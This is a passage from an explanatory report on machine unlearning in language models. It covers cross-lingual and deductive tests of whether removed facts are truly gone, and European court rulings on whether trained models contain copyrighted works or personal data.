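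### When the model is just bad at the language

Suppose a developer works in English to remove from a model the fact that Nora Tesselby has epilepsy, then asks about it in Kamba and gets nonsense. The removal may have worked in Kamba too, or the model may never have been able to answer in Kamba. The same uncertainty arises for most models in most of the world's languages.

Skow and colleagues count a language only if the fact was accessible there before unlearning. The right answer needed an average probability of at least 0.10, and at least 0.05 more than in the reference model. After learning facts in one language, their Llama model met a similar threshold in only 30% of the others, compared with about 65% for each of the other two models. Without such a filter, unlearning could have appeared to remove access in most of Llama's languages when the facts had never been accessible there.

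Another approach is to teach the model the facts in every test language, as Farashah and colleagues did. This makes a low score after removal easier to interpret. But the model has then been trained to state each fact in each language, unlike a model that learns of someone's illness from one English web page and can also state it in other languages.

Lizzo and Heck left out languages that a model was not built for, so they did not test Llama 3 in Chinese. They did test Mixtral in Chinese, where its general ability score was 0.05, compared with 0.59 in English. Mixtral failed the removal test in Chinese even when the removal was done in Chinese. Under this kind of test, a model's weakness in a language can therefore make a removal look like it failed, as well as make it look like it succeeded. Their fuller study also included Llama 2, which is essentially an English model, and no method passed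 in Spanish. They suspected that Llama 2 had merely memorised the Spanish sentences, and based their main conclusions on other models.

A bad translation could also make a fact look removed, because a model may answer wrongly when the question's meaning has changed. Lizzo and Heck had bilingual reviewers check 400 items in each language, and at least 93% passed. Skow and colleagues could not check 174 languages by hand and relied mostly on automatic scores, so their results for the smallest languages are less certain.

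The clearest check may be to let the model answer in a language it writes well, as Xiang and colleagues did, but this works only if the fact is available in that language. In *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts in ten languages and removed them in one. They then asked questions in that language and told the model to answer in another. This lowered the average overlap with the right answers from 0.066 to 0.024 instead of bringing facts back. The scores for retained facts dropped too, so the instruction itself had made answering harder.

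### Removal meant for one language only

The aim so far has been to remove a fact in every language. Shao and colleagues point out that someone might instead want to remove it in one language and keep it in the others, in which case removal that spreads to other languages is a fault. Their benchmark covers both aims, with 800 pairs of facts about events that happened after the release of the model they tested, Llama 3.1 8B.

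Each pair matches a target fact with a similar fact about a neighbouring topic. For example, a fact about Hurricane Helene may be paired with one about Hurricane Milton, another Atlantic storm of 2024. The model should keep the Milton fact in all ten languages, whether the Helene fact is meant to be removed from all of them or from only one. If it is meant to be removed from only one, the model should also keep the Helene fact in the other nine.

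The next table gives word-overlap scores for the first aim, averaged over removals in each of the ten languages. The reference model learned only the neighbouring facts.

| Model | Target facts, language of removal | Target facts, other languages | Neighbouring facts, language of removal | Neighbouring facts, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Reference | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
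| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that removal is incomplete across languages, because target scores were higher in the other languages than in the language of removal. Their reference model's score weakens that conclusion. It scored 0.21 on facts it had never learned, and all six methods they tested averaged below that in the other languages. The loss of neighbouring facts is a more serious problem. Even methods that protected these facts in the language of removal lost around half of them in the other languages, because the retain set was in that one language.

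Removal in some languages still failed badly to carry over to others. With GradDiff, removing facts in Bengali left a score of 0.519 on English questions, while removing them in English left 0.009 on Bengali questions.

None of the six methods achieved the second aim, which was to keep the target facts at their score of 0.81 in the other nine languages. The best method left them at 0.18. Neighbouring facts also fell in those languages, from 0.80 to 0.35 at best, so general damage explains part of the loss, but the target facts lost considerably more. Much of this damage did not show up on a standard reading test. Gradient ascent lowered the model's accuracy on that test only from 81% to 79%, but it lowered the score for neighbouring facts in the language of removal from 0.83 to 0.08.

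This seems to contradict Farashah and colleagues, who found that removal in one language mostly didn't affect the others. Both teams taught 8-billion-parameter models in ten languages and used some similar methods. But Farashah and colleagues removed 1% of what they had taught, while the benchmark of paired facts targeted half. Removing that much probably disturbs the shared core, whereas a small removal can succeed by changing how the model answers in one language. Nobody has checked this by varying the amount within one experiment, although Hwang and colleagues found that a larger forget set made target facts harder to separate from retained ones.

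Other methods may be able to confine removal to one language. When Lizzo and Heck subtracted only one language's remainder from the weights, the model kept the facts and nearly all its general ability in the other languages. Shao and colleagues did not test such a method.

They describe language-bound removal as a stress test of control and do not claim that it deletes the knowledge. It also has no obvious reference model, because a model trained without the Thai version of a fact could still learn the fact from the other nine languages and repeat it in Thai. By the same-statement standard, a fact removed only in Thai is not gone, since a Thai speaker with a translation app can ask for it in English. A developer might still want this kind of removal for a word that is an insult in one language and harmless in another.

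## Is a fact gone if it can be deduced from facts that remain?

A developer may remove the fact that Nora Tesselby has epilepsy, in every wording and language, but leave in the model the facts that she belongs to the Thursday group and that the group admits only people with epilepsy. Her epilepsy can be deduced from those two facts, so the removal meets the same-statement standard but not the same-consequences standard.

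*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines the stricter standard and tests whether existing methods meet it. Later researchers replaced the paper's invented facts with real ones and its fixed rules with a language model's judgement.

### The definition

Wu and colleagues write each fact as a triple, such as (Wyatt Ross, father, Xavier Ross) for "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross". The knowledge base *K* is the set of all facts a model holds, and *R* is the set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. For example, one rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.

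Applying the rules to *K* may produce new facts, and applying them to the enlarged set may produce more. Repeating this until no new facts appear gives the deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*), which contains all the facts in *K* and every fact that the rules let us deduce from them.

Suppose that a method aimed at the target fact *k* removes a set of facts *U*, so that *K* \ *U* remains. The method has deeply unlearned *k* if

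*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

A fact is fully unlearned if it is not among the remaining facts and cannot be deduced from them. If it has been removed but can still be deduced, the unlearning is superficial.

A developer could meet this condition by removing everything. Wu and colleagues therefore also define minimal deep unlearning, in which restoring any one of the removed facts would make the target deducible again. A target can have several minimal sets of removed facts, and they can differ in size.

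### A family-tree example

Imagine a model that holds ten facts about Ruth, Tom and Anna. The target fact is "Ruth's child is Tom". Three rules from Wu and colleagues' list apply:

- If B's mother is A, then A's child is B.
- If A's child is C, and B's sister is C, then A's child is B.
- If C's mother is A, and B's sister is C, then A's child is B.

Three sets of facts in the model each imply the target:

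- Tom's mother is Ruth.
- Ruth's child is Anna, and Tom's sister is Anna.
- Anna's mother is Ruth, and Tom's sister is Anna.

"Tom's mother is Ruth" implies the target by itself, so it must be removed. Both of the longer deductions need "Tom's sister is Anna", so removing that fact blocks both. The smallest removal that works is therefore the target and these two facts.

A developer who wanted to keep "Tom's sister is Anna" could instead remove both "Ruth's child is Anna" and "Anna's mother is Ruth". This removes four facts in all, but the set is also minimal, because returning any of the four would restore the target. Removing only "Ruth's child is Anna" would achieve nothing, since that fact follows from "Anna's mother is Ruth".

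Wu and colleagues score a method by comparing the facts it removed, *U*, with each minimal set *M*:

recall = the largest value of |*U* ∩ *M*| / |*M*| over all minimal sets *M*

accuracy = |(*K* \ *M*\*) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *M*\*|

Here *M*\* is the minimal set used to calculate recall. Recall is the share of the necessary removals the method made, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that survived. The table gives both scores for a cautious method and for a sweeping one, which deletes every entry that begins with Ruth or Tom.

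| Fact | Smallest removal that works | Cautious method | Sweeping method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's child is Tom (target) | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Tom's mother is Ruth | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Tom's sister is Anna | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Ruth's child is Anna | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Anna's mother is Ruth | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Ruth's job and birthplace (two facts) | Kept | Kept | Removed |
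| Tom's birth year | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Anna's job and birthplace (two facts) | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| **Recall** | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 3/3 = 1 |
| **Accuracy** | 7/7 = 1 | 7/7 = 1 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |

The cautious method has a recall of 0.67, and the target still follows with certainty from the facts about Anna. The same is true of any recall below 1. If the target no longer followed, one could restore the facts that did not need to be removed, one by one, until those still missing formed a minimal set. The method would have removed all of that set, so its recall would be 1. A lower recall shows only how much of the necessary removal the method has done.

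Finding the best-matching minimal set can take an impractical amount of computation, so Wu and colleagues generate many minimal sets at random and use the best match among them. For more than half of the facts in their data, this produced 6 to 17 different sets.

### What it costs to remove one fact

For their experiments, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people, linked by 400 family relationships and described by 300 facts about jobs, birthplaces and birth years. They wrote 48 rules for the family relationships. Four models learned all 700 facts. The researchers then removed 55 of the relationships, one at a time, and averaged the results.

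The researchers tested gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter. The task vector method trains a copy of the model until it overlearns the target, then shifts the original's weights in the opposite direction. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy but lowers the probability of the words that the copy favours. The researchers increased the strength of each method until recall reached at least 0.8, then recorded how many other facts the model retained.

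| Accuracy once recall reaches 0.8 | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimisation | Task vectors | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even in the best result, 0.77, removing one family relationship destroyed nearly a quarter of everything else the model had learned about these people, or roughly 160 facts. Most of the lost facts were close to the target. When gradient ascent reached the required recall on the two Llama models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts but only about 0.6 for family relationships. Removing only the target caused very little loss.

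The two larger models did better, and Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models understand better how facts are connected. This is little more than a guess, because they tested only four models, from several different families.

The experiment also tested the methods on a task they were not built for. Each method received only the target fact and had to remove the supporting facts without knowing which they were. The results show that removing a fact does not automatically remove the facts that imply it, but they leave open whether a method would succeed if given the whole minimal set.

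A reference model retrained without the sentence "Ruth's child is Tom" would also fail this test, because it would still learn that Tom's mother is Ruth. For the model to pass, the developer would first have to add the supporting facts to the forget set.

### Facts that a model only half believes

In a knowledge base of this kind, a model either holds a fact or does not. Real models assign more confidence to some facts than to others, and many everyday inferences are only probable. Wei, Niu and colleagues tried to account for both in a 2025 conference paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (not the 2026 paper of the same name).

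They took real facts from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and chose 200 that each of two models already held. To test whether a model held a candidate fact, they turned it into a question with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown", and adjusted the model's probabilities to match how often it was right. A fact counted as held if the model chose "Yes" and was at least as certain as it would be if it split its probability equally between "Yes" and one other option.

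Wei and colleagues collected the facts that, after unlearning, still connected the target fact's subject to its object in up to three steps. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how confidently one could infer the target from those facts alone. The effectiveness score is the average proportional fall in this rating, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the target can no longer be inferred). For comparison, the researchers also calculated the score from the target fact alone, as an ordinary test would.

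The table shows some results for targets phrased as yes-or-no questions during unlearning. The last column gives the share of nearby facts outside the supporting set for which the model's answer stayed the same. Some runs changed all the model's weights, and others trained only a small set of added weights.

| Model, method and weights trained | Effectiveness, target alone | Effectiveness, supporting facts included | Nearby answers unchanged |
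|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, gradient ascent, all | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3, negative preference optimisation, added | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5, negative preference optimisation, all | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5, gradient ascent, added | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

Including the supporting facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most of the 40 runs, and by more than 30% in over half of them. The drop was often smallest where unlearning had done the most general damage, because those models had lost the supporting facts too.

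When the researchers phrased the targets as ordinary sentences during unlearning but used the same test, gradient ascent on Llama 3 scored only 0.16 for the target alone and 0.08 with supporting facts, and 95% of nearby answers stayed the same. Much of the 0.80 in the first row may therefore come from the model learning to avoid "Yes" in this kind of question.

Wei and colleagues checked the judge against three doctoral students on 50 targets and found a strong correlation. In some disagreements, the students had missed a connection that the judge found among a target's 50 to 100 supporting facts. In others, the judge had missed an inference that took several steps.

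### Finding and cutting the supporting facts

Removing only the target fact can leave behind other facts from which it can be deduced. For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that Arthur Weasley is the father of both. Wang and colleagues removed some of these supporting facts along with the target, using facts from the Harry Potter novels.

Their method prompts the model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about each person or thing that appears in the answers, to find chains of facts that lead to the target's object. It also reads names that don't appear in the answers from the model's internal activity. This raised the share of targets with a usable chain from 76% to 93% in Gemma 4 and from 91% to 96% in Qwen3.5.

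Second, another language model checks whether each chain supports the target, and the method discards any chain containing a fact that the original model did not know. Third, it calculates a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that includes at least one from every chain and has the lowest total confidence from the original model. The method therefore tends to remove facts that the model was unsure of.

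Wang and colleagues compared three forget sets for 100 targets, using negative preference optimisation together with ordinary training on a retain set. The score for broken chains measures how much the supporting chains have weakened, and a chain counts as fully broken once the model gets any of its facts wrong.

| Model and forget set | Facts to remove | Broken chains | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
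|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, targets only | 100 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5, targets and minimum cut | 236 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5, targets and all supporting facts | 616 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4, targets only | 100 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4, targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4, targets and all supporting facts | 639 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

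Choosing which supporting facts to remove clearly preserves more knowledge than removing them all. Removing all of them with plain gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation gave Gemma a perfect 1.00 for broken chains, but it did so by breaking the model, which scored zero for nearby answers and for reasoning.

Some of the minimum cut's improvement over removing only the targets comes from its larger forget set. The researchers tested this by enlarging the target-only set to 236 examples. For Qwen3.5 with plain negative preference optimisation, this raised the score for broken chains from 0.79 to 0.89, compared with 0.93 for the minimum cut. About three quarters of the gain came from the extra training examples. For the version of the method in the table, the share was about half. The minimum cut also damaged nearby knowledge more than the enlarged target-only set did, with all five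 methods they tried.

The approach also works less well as the number of targets grows. The average score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The search probably found a smaller share of the supporting chains for the added targets, and the minimum cut can only break chains the search has found.

### Questions that take several steps

Other researchers put the indirect questions to the unlearned model itself. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 forget well-known people such as Stephen King. Before unlearning, they asked the model about each person, then about the things it had mentioned, and built their test questions from the answers. A one-step question would be "Who wrote *The Shining*?", and a two-step question would be "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?"

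They averaged the results over 12 unlearning methods and variants:

| Share of correct answers | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| After unlearning | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

After unlearning, the model answered a larger share of the three-step questions correctly than of the one-step questions, although it had done worse on them before. Its score fell to about 20% of the original on one-step questions and 40% on three-step questions. There was no reference model for comparison, so some of the correct answers may be guesses, and longer questions contain more clues to guess from.

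Shah and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the model's internal activity. For a direct question, the author's name typically becomes readable in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the book's title appears in the first third of the layers and the author's name later. An unlearning method that mainly disrupts the layers where a direct answer usually appears could miss the two-step route. They did not test this explanation by blocking the two-step route.

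Aliases made recovery slightly easier. Using another name for the person or thing in the middle of a two-step question raised the share of correct answers from 27.0% to 29.4%. Prompting the model to work through the question step by step made no difference.

Unlike tests of deep unlearning, these questions require the model to use the target fact itself. To answer the one about Jack Torrance, the model has to know that he is in *The Shining* and that King wrote the book. King's authorship is the fact that should have been removed, so a correct answer suggests that it is still in the model and that the usual question no longer brings it out. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between reasoning forward from a fact to its consequences and reconstructing a fact from others that support it. Removing the model's knowledge of Jack Torrance would stop it answering this question, but it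 would still know that King wrote the book.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) report almost no leakage of this kind in *GONE*. They used only direct questions to train Llama 3 to forget facts taken mainly from Wikidata. Their own method, which protects neighbouring facts during unlearning, scored 1.000 for removal on two-step and three-step questions, against 0.406 for negative preference optimisation. It scored only 0.725 on questions that reversed the fact. On retained facts, the original model scored 0.728, their method 0.698 and negative preference optimisation 0.938, so their method barely changed the original score and negative preference optimisation somehow improved on it.

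### Six logical forms

Most multi-step tests use chains, where the answer to one step leads to the next. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used six logical forms to test six unlearning methods on three models. Its removal score is the percentage fall in correct answers, so 100 means the model no longer gets any right, and a negative score means it gets more right than before.

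The example questions in the table show how each form might reveal Nora Tesselby's epilepsy. NPO is negative preference optimisation, and RMU is representation misdirection.

| Form | Example | NPO, Llama 3.1 | RMU, Llama 3.1 | NPO, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What illness does Nora have? | 71.9 | 22.0 | 58.9 |
| Chain | Which organ does Nora's illness affect? | 60.6 | 33.0 | 65.9 |
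| General rule applied to a case | Anyone with epilepsy may join the Thursday group. May Nora? | 63.0 | 6.8 | 55.0 |
| Alias | What illness does Clara Arrowfield have? | 59.9 | 81.6 | 50.0 |
| Shared property | What do Nora and another member of the group have in common? | 44.3 | 87.9 | 66.1 |
| Elimination | Nora has asthma, migraine or epilepsy, but not the first two. Which does she have? | 31.4 | 81.3 | 15.9 |
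| Denied consequence | No airline pilot has epilepsy. Can Nora be an airline pilot? | 26.8 | 10.6 | 41.8 |

On Llama 3.1, negative preference optimisation had removal scores of 72 on direct questions and 61 on chains, but only 27 on denied consequences. A developer who tested only the first two would miss the low score. No single form is the hardest in every case. Elimination questions were difficult for gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and task vectors. On Llama 3.1, RMU handled them well but failed almost completely when the model had to apply a general rule.

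An alias can also be handled like any other deduction from two premises. "Clara Arrowfield has epilepsy" and "Nora Tesselby writes as Clara Arrowfield" together imply the target fact, that Nora Tesselby has epilepsy. A developer can remove the diagnosis under both names or remove the link between the names.

A model can answer some of these questions without the missing fact. The elimination question about Nora contains its own answer. In one of Qian and colleagues' examples, every student of Dumbledore learns advanced magic and someone does not, and the question is what follows. Someone who has never heard of Dumbledore can still deduce that this person is not his student. A reference model would show how many points can be scored on such questions without the missing fact, but the comparison here is only with the original model.

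A fact can also seem to be gone when it is still there, because a model that can no longer reason may fail a multi-step question. One method, PALU, removed the most from Llama 3.1 on the Wikidata questions, but it also halved the model's score on a reasoning test. RMU kept 99.2% of the reasoning score but removed little.

### Which inferences should count?

Adding a rule to *R* can only add facts to the closure, so a new rule can make deep unlearning harder but never easier. With no rules, removing only the target would be enough. Someone who reports that a model has deeply unlearned a fact therefore has to say which rules they used.

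Even the family rules do not always hold. If Camila's husband is Wyatt's father, Wyatt may be her stepson rather than her son. Two of the rules for "child" that Wu and colleagues list would also count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child, presumably by mistake. If a program applied such rules mechanically, a developer would have to remove facts that do not imply the target.

A judge can weigh the strength of an inference instead of accepting or rejecting a rule, but someone must then decide how strong the inference has to be. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, a model had lost confidence that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the first fact from these two. The inference is a good guess, but the company could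 also own buildings that other architects designed.

A fixed probability threshold is not enough to decide whether a fact can still be deduced. Suppose one person in a hundred has epilepsy, and the facts left in a model raise the probability that Nora Tesselby has it to 40%. A test that counts only inferences with a probability above 50% would pass this model, although the remaining facts make her diagnosis 40 times as probable as a stranger's. A better test would compare what a judge can conclude with the model's remaining facts and without them. Reference models correct for lucky guesses in much the same way.

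The choice of inferences also affects what counts as damage. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) distinguishes under-forgetting, where the target can still be recovered through rewordings or related facts, from over-forgetting, where nearby knowledge disappears. Its tests of retained knowledge start with facts very close to the target. If the target is the Challenger disaster, for example, the model should still know other facts about the space shuttle Challenger. But facts this close often imply the target.

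Researchers handle this conflict differently. In Shah and colleagues' study, unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on questions about facts one step from the target from 98.9% to 61.7%, and they count the whole loss as damage. Wu and colleagues would count some losses of this kind as necessary. Dahal and colleagues test retention only on facts from which they found no path of up to three steps to the target, so their scores do not cover facts that support the target but that a user might want to keep. Figures for the loss of other knowledge are not comparable across these studies.

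### Who puts the facts together?

In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a program applied the rules. Wei and colleagues used a stronger language model to make the inference, and in the multi-step tests the unlearned model had to infer the fact itself. A model that holds both premises but never combines them can fail the first two kinds of test and pass the third.

That would be weak protection for Nora Tesselby. A user who gets both facts from the model can combine them without help, or paste them into a more capable model. When a deduction takes two easy steps, it matters little whether the unlearned model can make it. The model's own reasoning matters more when the deduction is long or technical, because many users could not make it without the model.

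However, the judge is given the target, an advantage most users lack. Wei and colleagues show it a statement and ask whether certain facts support that statement, having chosen those facts because they connect the statement's subject to its object. Wang and colleagues also search towards a known answer. Somebody who knows nothing about Nora's health would have to think of asking about her Thursday evenings, then about the group's admission rule, and then recognise what the two answers mean together. These scores therefore overestimate what a stranger could find out. They are better estimates for an employer who already suspects epilepsy and wants confirmation.

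A fairer test for the stranger's case would be to give the judge everything the model reveals about Nora and ask an open question about her health. Similarly, under personal data law, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

### When the supporting facts are common knowledge

In an example from Wei and colleagues, a model may no longer output that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still contain the information that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. To block the inference, a developer would have to remove one of these. Removing the general statement about craters would damage the model's knowledge of geology to hide a fact about one mountain. That statement is also only partly true, since meteorites form craters too.

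In most deductions about a private person, one premise is about the person and the other is more general. The minimum cut will often keep the general one, because models tend to assign higher confidence to facts that appear in many texts, and the method penalizes removing high-confidence facts more heavily. But if the model assigns lower confidence to the Thursday group's admission rule than to Nora's membership, the method will remove the rule, even though other patients may need it.

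Removing the rule may also achieve nothing. If the clinic publishes it on its website, a user can get Nora's membership from the model and the rule from the site. The definition of deep unlearning misses this because it considers only what the model knows. It could be extended by adding the set of public facts *P* to those that remain in the model:

*k* ∉ Ω((*K* \ *U*) ∪ *P*, *R*)

If the admission rule is in *P*, removing it from the model no longer helps, so the developer has to remove Nora's membership. *P* often determines which premise to remove, a choice the original definition leaves open.

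Under the extended condition, removal cannot work if the target follows from public facts alone, because the target then belongs to the closure whatever the developer takes out of the model. This applies to the Mount Fuji example and to any hazardous technique that a reader could assemble from textbooks. The developer can then only make the deduction slower or more difficult, and neither recall nor accuracy measures that added time or difficulty.

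## Does the courts' test carry over to a trained model?

Judges can look at a post before ordering a platform to take it down, but when a claim concerns a trained model, they first have to decide whether the disputed content is in the model at all. Two courts gave different answers within a week in November 2025, one about photographs in an image generator and the other about song lyrics in a language model.

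### Song lyrics in the weights

GEMA, a German society that licenses music for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI's training data had included the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers had given the chatbot simple prompts such as "What are the lyrics of [title]?" and "Please give me the first verse too", and it had answered with large parts of the songs without searching the web.

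OpenAI replied that its models store no training texts and only reflect patterns learned from the data as a whole. It also accused GEMA of provoking the answers. To show how far a user can steer a model, OpenAI had the chatbot solve 13 small riddles, such as another word for "without breath" and six times six, and string the answers together. The resulting text contained lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this demonstration made GEMA's case more plausible, since GEMA had needed only a few simple questions.

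The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled for GEMA on most points on 11 November 2025. In its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court first found that the models had memorised the lyrics. OpenAI had trained on them, the models output them in response to simple questions, and they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

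The judges then had to decide whether a memorised text is a copy. In German law, a copy is any physical fixation of a work that can make it perceptible to the human senses, if necessary with technical aids. The court held that lyrics spread across a model's weights can still meet this definition, because some JPEG files also scatter the information about a picture. The model doesn't have to contain a separate, identifiable record of the lyrics. It only has to be able to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce them. The court left open how memorisation works in detail.

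Inferring what a model contains from what it outputs works for lyrics because a model is very unlikely to guess a whole verse. It works less well for short facts, which a model can guess, so a court would need further evidence that the answer came from training, such as a comparison with a reference model.

### How much of a song has to come out

The chatbot's answers contained many errors. It had reproduced so much of five of the songs that the court saw no room for doubt. The court examined the other four more closely.

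| Song | What the answer reproduced | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "36 Grad" | The chorus, 25 words | An invented first verse |
| "Männer" | The first four lines, 15 words | Invented text elsewhere |
| "Über den Wolken" | The first verse and the chorus | Invented text elsewhere |
| "Es schneit" | The chorus | Different punctuation, one word spelt in three ways, invented verses |

All four answers infringed copyright. The test is whether creative elements of the original are recognisable in the answer, and the overall impression of the two texts does not matter. The court therefore checked whether each fragment was original enough to be protected on its own. In the 15 words from "Männer", it pointed to the four parallel lines and the contrast between outward strength and secret tears. Adding invented lines around such a fragment does not make the answer lawful.

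This is the same-wording standard with a generous tolerance for errors. Liu and colleagues' word-for-word test would probably have missed the lines from "Männer".

The standard also excludes the information in a work, because copyright does not protect it. The court accepted that a developer may transfer such information from training texts into a model's weights. A model that can explain what "Männer" is about but cannot reproduce its lines does not contain a copy.

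The order forbids OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its models and from reproducing or publishing them in answers, even in altered form. OpenAI had argued that nobody can undo training and that, given the state of research, unlearning particular content was impossible. The court nevertheless refused a six-month transition period. OpenAI had said that training a new model takes six months, and by then it had known about the complaint for more than a year. In effect, the judges expected it to retrain or buy a licence.

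### Why the English court found no copy

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show a sufficient connection with the UK. Its remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", namely the model itself. Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that the High Court accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a model could in principle be an infringing copy.

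In Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court held on 4 November 2025 that the Stable Diffusion model was not an infringing copy. In a passage quoted by Wiggin (2025), the judge describes the model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". OpenAI made much the same argument in a Munich court and lost.

The difference is partly due to the evidence. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's weights store no visual information from the training images. The English court therefore did not have to consider anything like GEMA's chat transcripts on this point.

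| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Lyrics of nine songs | Photographs |
| What both sides accepted | The lyrics were in the training data | The weights store no visual information from the training images |
| Legal question | Did OpenAI reproduce the lyrics in its models? | Is the model an infringing copy? |
| Deciding point | Simple questions bring the lyrics out | The weights do not store a copy |
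| Result | The models contain copies | The model is not a copy |

The courts also disagree about the law. LG München I inferred what a model contains from its outputs, while the English judge asked what the weights store. If an image generator were shown to reproduce a particular photograph almost perfectly, the model would probably count as containing a copy under the Munich approach. The English judgment gives no clear answer for that case, because the parties had agreed that the weights contained no such copy.

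Neither judgment is final. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal, saying that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the law (High Court, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

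In a related case before the EU Court of Justice, *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian operator of news sites complains about Google's Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the claimant's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He does examine the trained model itself, but in a part of his opinion that he calls hypothetical (Szpunar, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). If the Court follows his advice, it will leave open whether weights can contain a copy.

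Szpunar does want the Court to rule on answers that Gemini bases on news articles it retrieves from the web. He thinks these answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that following an article's phrasing too closely can infringe those rights, while the facts remain free to use. LG München I made the same distinction between words and information.

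### When an answer is the operator's own statement

Another chamber of the Munich court dealt with false claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publishing business with the German word for "scam", suggested by Google's autocomplete, produced an overview that began with "Yes". The overview accused the business of dubious practices and subscription traps, and falsely linked it to other companies. The first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different company.

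Two publishing companies applied for an interim injunction. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it had to act only on obvious violations that someone had reported. LG München I (2026) treated the overviews as Google's own statements (judgment of 28 May 2026, 26 O 869/26). The overviews summarised the search results in new words and in their own order, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. Google therefore could not rely on the exemption for hosts in the Digital Services Act.

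The judges were willing to consider that Google might have to check an overview only after a complaint. But they saw no reason to limit the check to obvious violations, because Google can compare an overview with its source pages. They also worried that if Google were not fully responsible, nobody would be, because the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages for a claim that the pages did not make.

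By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed to include a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. This change did not end the case, because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

The publishers lost on one point. They wanted to forbid the claim that they used dubious methods to sell subscriptions and collect debts, but neither overview contained it. At most, readers might form that opinion themselves. LG München I held that a court can ban an implied message only if it is a factual claim that readers are bound to infer. This rule about inference is much narrower than the one the EU Court applied to sensitive data in *OT*.

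### Personal data in a model

The publishers could not use data protection law, since the GDPR protects only natural persons. For people like Nora Tesselby it is the obvious route, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed it in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. The Board rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Authorities have to assess each model separately, and a model is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

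- that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone could obtain such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to

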